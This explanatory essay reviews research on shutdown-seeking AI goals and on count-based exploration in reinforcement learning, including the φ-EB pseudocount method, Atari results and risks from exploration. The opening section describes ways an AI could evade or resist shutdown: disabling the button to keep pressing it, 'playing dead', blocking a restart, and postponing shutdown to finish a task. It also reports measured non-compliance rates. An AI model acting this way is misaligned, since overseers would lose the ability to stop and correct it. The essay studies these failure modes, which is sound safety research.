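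Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that an AI seeking to shut down might destroy many people along with itself, or might think it must also destroy every copy of itself. Conitzer would make a quick and graceful exit part of the goal, and would have the AI aim to shut down by pressing the button rather than by any available means. The 2016 theory can't express such a preference without modification, because by Lemma 6 every certain and immediate death is worth exactly 0. AIμ is therefore indifferent between a harmless death and a catastrophic one. Designers would need to add explicit death-states with different rewards, and would then face the usual difficulty of specifying which outcomes are acceptable.

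Death in the theory is also permanent, whereas people can switch a real system back on. An AI that wanted never to run again might try to stop people from restarting it. Goldstein and Robinson think an AI would usually do better to attempt shutdown directly, since trying to disempower people first could lead them to block it. They add that people who noticed such an attempt could let the AI shut down.

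An AI might also leave successors behind, perhaps because it built other systems to help it reach the button. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to give these systems the same goal of shutdown, because it would have the same trouble controlling them that people have controlling AI. I find this unconvincing. People worry about the AI they build because they will have to live with it, but an AI that is about to shut down won't have to live with its successors. Martin and colleagues' value function gives no weight to anything that happens after the agent's death, so a successor would matter to the agent only if it affected the agent's rewards or its chance of dying.

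All of this assumes that the AI has the goal its designers intended, but training might produce a different one. An AI rewarded for pressing a shutdown button may learn the goal of pressing the button rather than shutting down, and then disable the button so it can keep pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that building the goal deeper into the learning process might help, and cite Martin and colleagues' negative rewards as an example. But AIμ maximises reward by definition, while rewards only shape a real system's behaviour through training, so negative rewards do not guarantee that a real system will aim to shut down. Conitzer notes that instructions are only one influence on a language model's behaviour. A model previously trained to complete every objective might postpone shutdown until it had finished its secondary task.

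Even an agent with the right goal may behave differently in a new environment. Gunter and colleagues prove that if all nearly optimal policies shut down promptly in one environment, policies somewhat closer to optimal will also do so in a sufficiently similar one. The exception is a policy that "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but allows the agent to leave. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state, and the agent may then never shut down. An agent with negative rewards could seek out such a state if its rewards there were close to zero.

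In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (October 2026) tested how seven current models responded to shutdown requests inserted into recorded tasks. Non-compliance rates were 0.8% and 3.6% on two sets of benchmark tasks and 1.4% in recorded developer sessions. These rates measure compliance with requests, not whether an AI with shutdown as its goal would be safe.

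## How can an agent explore by counting features instead of states?

Martin's second paper moves from universal agents to a practical problem. A learning program has to choose between actions that have earned high rewards so far and actions it knows little about. In 2017 most programs used ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value. This method is easy to program, but an agent that must cross several rooms to reach its first reward is unlikely to get there by chance. Martin and colleagues wanted an agent that would head for the parts of its environment it knew least about.

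### Why counting states stops working

In a small environment, the agent can keep a table of how often it has visited each state and add a bonus to the reward for rarely visited ones. A common bonus is β/√N, where N is the number of visits and β sets the strength. With β = 1, a state with 4 visits earns a bonus of 0.5 and a state with 100 visits earns 0.1. The bonus uses a square root because the error in an average of N observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so it tracks how wrong the agent's estimate could still be. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this bonus as optimal or nearly optimal when a table can hold every state, even in very random environments.

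A table of visit counts for each state doesn't work in large environments. An Atari screen has 160 × 210 pixels with 128 possible values each, so the number of possible screens has more than 70,000 digits. A game can produce only a tiny fraction of them, but that is still far more than an agent can visit. Nearly every count stays at zero, and as Sasikumar explains, the agent then treats a state that closely resembles a familiar one as completely unknown. All unvisited states earn the same bonus, so the bonus can't guide the agent toward any particular one.

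*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) addressed this problem with pseudocounts, which estimate how often a state has in effect been visited. A model assigns each screen a probability, which is higher if the screen resembles earlier ones, and the method converts these probabilities into pseudocounts. A screen the agent has never seen can therefore have a pseudocount above zero.

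Martin and colleagues kept the conversion but replaced the model of screens. Their agent already described each state by a list of features and estimated the state's value as a weighted sum of them (linear function approximation). They counted how often each of these features had occurred, so they didn't need to design a separate model for exploration. They also thought this approach was more principled, because two states should count as similar only if they share the features that determine value.

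### The algorithm

Writing φ for the list of features, they named their method the φ-Exploration-Bonus algorithm, or φ-EB. At each time step the program does the following:

1. For each feature, it estimates the probability of the feature's present value as (N + ½)/(t + 1), where N is the number of the t past steps on which the feature had that value. The added ½ means that a value the agent has never seen still gets some probability.
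2. It multiplies these estimates together to get ρ, the density of the whole feature list.
3. It adds the present observation to the counts and calculates the density again, which gives ρ′.
4. It calculates the pseudocount, N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).
5. It adds β/√N̂ to the reward and passes the total to the learning algorithm.

The formula in step 4 comes from treating the densities as ordinary frequencies. If the agent had seen the state N̂ times in n̂ steps, the state's frequency would be N̂/n̂ before the new observation and (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1) after it. Setting these equal to ρ and ρ′ and eliminating n̂ gives the formula. A large relative increase in density after one more sighting means the state was new, while a very small one means it was already familiar.

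In the paper's example, an agent with three binary features has seen (0,1,0) three times. Martin and colleagues calculate the densities of two feature lists it has not seen. The pseudocounts and bonuses below follow from their formulas, with β = 0.05.

| Features | Times seen | Density before | Density after one more sighting | Pseudocount | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1,0) | 3 | 0.670 | 0.729 | 3.07 | 0.03 |
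| (1,1,0) | 0 | 0.096 | 0.243 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| (1,0,1) | 0 | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

A table of visits would give both (1,1,0) and (1,0,1) a count of zero. Their pseudocounts differ because (1,1,0) shares two features with what the agent has seen, while (1,0,1) shares none. The computation per step depends on the number of features and does not grow with the number of states or the length of the history.

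### What the theorem covers

Martin and colleagues prove that the density of a state is at most its average similarity to past states, where the similarity of two binary lists is the share of features on which they agree. The density is a product of M probabilities, one for each feature, so it is no larger than its M-th root, which is the geometric mean of those probabilities. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean. Each probability is the share of past steps that agree with the present state on that feature, so their ordinary mean is the average similarity.

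So a state unlike anything in the history must have a low density, but a low-density state can still be very similar to past states. For example, if a state has 100 features, and each had its present value on 900 of the last 1,000 steps, the state's average similarity to the past is 0.9, but its density is 0.9 to the power 100, or about 0.00003.

The theorem applies to the paper's "naive pseudocount", t × ρ, which is only 0.03 here. The formula in step 4 gives about 90 for the same state, which is far more sensible for such a familiar state. Martin and colleagues report that this version is usually larger and works better in practice. They expect analogous results for it but don't prove any. The same bound can't hold exactly for this version, because (1,0,1) in the table has no similarity to the past but has a pseudocount of 0.08. The excess is small, so a slightly looser bound might hold.

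A more practical weakness comes from multiplying the features' probabilities as if the features were independent. After an agent has seen (0,0) and (1,1) once each, each feature has been 0 once and 1 once. All four combinations therefore get a density of 0.25 and a pseudocount of 1.08, including (0,1) and (1,0), which have never occurred. If the first feature recorded which of two rooms the agent was in and the second whether it held a key, carrying the key into the other room for the first time would earn no more bonus than repeating a combination it had already seen.

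*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) uses a bonus that accounts for such combinations. It replaces the count with a matrix Λ that records how features have occurred together, and the bonus is proportional to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). After ten sightings each of (0,0) and (1,1), and with the usual starting matrix, the expression is 0.31 for (1,1) and 0.72 for the unseen (0,1). Martin and colleagues' pseudocount would be the same for both. The matrix method also has a guarantee on how fast the agent learns, which depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. But the guarantee requires rewards and transitions to be linear in the features, a condition few real problems are known to satisfy.

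### Five Atari games

Martin and colleagues tested their bonus on five Atari games where exploration is hard. Their agents learned with Sarsa(λ), which updates its value estimates from the actions the agent takes. They used the Blob-PROST feature set, a large set of handmade binary features that record where coloured blobs appear on the screen and the relative positions of pairs of blobs. The pairs capture some of the combinations that the independence assumption would otherwise miss. They trained each agent on 100 million frames (80 million for Q*bert), then averaged its score over 500 games. The baseline used the same features and learning algorithm with ε-greedy exploration, so any difference should come from the bonus.

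| Game | Training runs | With the bonus | ε-greedy baseline | Best other method listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 5 | 2745.4 | 399.5 | 3459 |
| Venture | 5 | 1169.2 | 0.0 | 1245 |
| Frostbite | 2 | 2770.1 | 1394.3 | 5214 |
| Q*bert | 2 | 4111.8 | 3895.3 | 19220 |
| Freeway | 2 | 0.0 | 29.9 | 34 |

The gain was clearest in games where rewards are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of traps and locked doors, the baseline seldom left the first room and stopped improving after about 20 million frames, while the agent with the bonus reached as many as 14 rooms. Only an agent using the 2016 pseudocounts scored higher, and it needed a neural network. The gain on Q*bert was 6% across two runs, which is weak evidence that the bonus helped there.

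In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. With β = 0.05, the value used for all five games after a rough search, the agent stood still, collecting bonuses for new arrangements of traffic, and scored zero. Lowering β to 0.035 raised its score above the baseline. The paper's learning curve for Freeway uses the lower value, but its table of scores still reports the zero.

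Martin and colleagues say this fits their view that an agent should measure novelty in features relevant to its task. It also counts against their claim that the features used for value are the right ones. When estimating value, the agent can learn to ignore a passing lorry by giving the lorry's features a weight near zero, but the density has no such weights, so every feature affects it, even those irrelevant to the score.

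*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives a more recent example of the problem. A machine has an alarm that will ring once or never. At the start, the agent can either find out whether the alarm will ring, after which a display goes dark, or keep the display running and watch random digits and colours, generated by a rule the agent already knows. The paper proves that over 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises a simple pseudocount bonus chooses the display. The example has no game score, so a smaller β would not help.

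Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, give slow-moving traffic as an example of the same trap. Their agent, Wayfarer, learns features by comparing the screens before and after an action and predicting which action it took. Traffic that moves regardless of the agent helps little with this prediction, so training favours features the agent can influence. Performance fell when Lintunen and Machado removed this step.

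### What came after

Martin and colleagues ended by acknowledging that it was not obvious how to combine their method with neural networks, which had driven most of the recent progress. A network's features change as it trains, so earlier counts may refer to features that no longer exist.

In *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation*, Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2018) found one way around this. They credit the 2017 paper with showing that counting fixed, handmade features leads to good exploration, and they set out to count learned features instead. The successor representation of a state lists how often the agent expects to visit each state from there, with later visits discounted. The estimates start at zero, and their total rises towards a fixed limit as the agent keeps returning to the state. A low total therefore suggests few visits, so its reciprocal can serve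 as an exploration bonus.

On Atari, their agent averaged 1,395 on Montezuma's Revenge after 100 million frames, against 0 for a similar network without the bonus. On Venture it averaged 1,349, but the network without the bonus averaged 1,220. Martin and colleagues' earlier baseline had scored 0 on Venture, so a stronger learner can apparently close most of the gap there without an exploration bonus.

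Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced counts with prediction error. One network with fixed random weights turns each screen into numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. The prediction error is large on unfamiliar screens and serves as the bonus. This method was the first to beat average human play on Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. But it needed a lot of experience, and Machado and colleagues report an average score of 525 after 100 million frames.

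It was hard to tell what the bonuses contributed because each method used a different learner and training budget. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) compared several bonus methods using the same learner and 200 million frames. The 2016 pseudocounts matched the newer bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, at about 5,000 points. On five of the six hard games, bonuses did no better than ε-greedy exploration, and on easier games they often made performance worse. The 2017 paper had held the learner fixed in its main comparison, but it tested no game where exploration was easy.

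The highest scores came from methods that do not maximise bonuses. *Go-Explore* (2019) saves promising states, returns to them and explores from there. It averaged 43,763 on Montezuma's Revenge, or 666,474 with some knowledge of the game built in. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) run many copies of a game at once and restart failed copies from the most successful one, using novelty to break ties. Programs trained on the resulting routes averaged 196,312 on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,436 on Venture. Both methods depend on restoring a saved game, which an agent in the physical world cannot do. The second also uses far more than 100 million frames.

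Researchers have recently applied counting to training language models to reason, where a model can settle too early on a few ways of answering. *Count Counts* (2025) proposes count-based rewards to address this. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) computes a matrix bonus like the one above from the model's hidden states, and uses it both to choose among the model's answers and to train it further. This is close to Martin and colleagues' idea of measuring novelty in a representation the system already has, except that the features here are learned.

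Choosing the features is still difficult. *CDE* (2025) reports an attempt to count patterns of reasoning by grouping similar sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning. The embeddings did not distinguish different lines of reasoning, so the paper's method uses the model's own signals of novelty instead.

### Exploring and dying

An agent that keeps trying unfamiliar things may eventually try something fatal. In a video game this does little harm, because the game starts again. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 48 Atari games with no reward except their own prediction errors. They also removed the signal that a game had ended, so dying only sent the agent back to the beginning. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because they had seen the beginning many times and could predict it well,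 so returning there earned little reward. In Breakout, for instance, losing the last life replaces a half-demolished wall with the complete wall that starts every game.

Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-game signal because it can leak information about the game's real reward. In some games, when the signal is present, a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough to produce high scores.

Conitzer cites the study as experimental support for the idea that advanced AI may resist being shut down. The support is limited, because death for these agents was something "to be avoided only if it is boring". Agents readily die on purpose when it helps them. In *First return, then explore* (2020), a version of Go-Explore learned to sacrifice lives in Montezuma's Revenge to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance sooner, because losing a life carried no penalty.

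A bonus such as β/√N̂ is always positive, so under the 2016 definitions it would act as a small reward for each further step the agent survives. But it would also draw the agent towards whatever it had not yet tried, including jumping off a cliff, and a universal agent cannot come back from death.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that thorough exploration can destroy or incapacitate an agent, a danger Catt also warns of in a later thesis. Their agents are asymptotically optimal, meaning that in any computable environment their value approaches the best achievable from their current situation. They assume that the true environment never offers near-maximal reward forever. Under the strongest version of their theorem, any given event, with probability 1, either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent.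 If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or becomes unable to cause its own destruction, which they count as incapacitation.

The proof uses a lemma that such an agent must keep trying every course of action. Suppose it gave up on one after a thousand attempts. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but in it attempt 1,001 brings maximal reward for ever. To be optimal there as well, the agent has to make that attempt, and the same argument applies to the next one. If each attempt carries at least a probability ε of destruction, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to 0 as n grows.

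The term "incapacitated" is broad enough that it would include an agent that happened to live where nothing could destroy it, and Cohen and colleagues concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program. They defend it for an advanced agent in the real world, because such an agent would have to lose most of its other abilities to lose access to every means of destruction.

AIXI escapes the theorem because it explores too little. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a simplified version of AIXI can take a certain reward of 0.5 at each step or test an alternative that gives a reward of 1 from some unknown time onwards, or never. At the start, one test is worthwhile because its value is 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the certain reward. After a failed test at step 100, another is worth less than 0.46, so the agent never tries again. It may miss the higher reward, but Cohen and colleagues call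 this reasonable given the harm exploration can do.

They propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a human. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over control goes to 0. The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task but must not explore recklessly.
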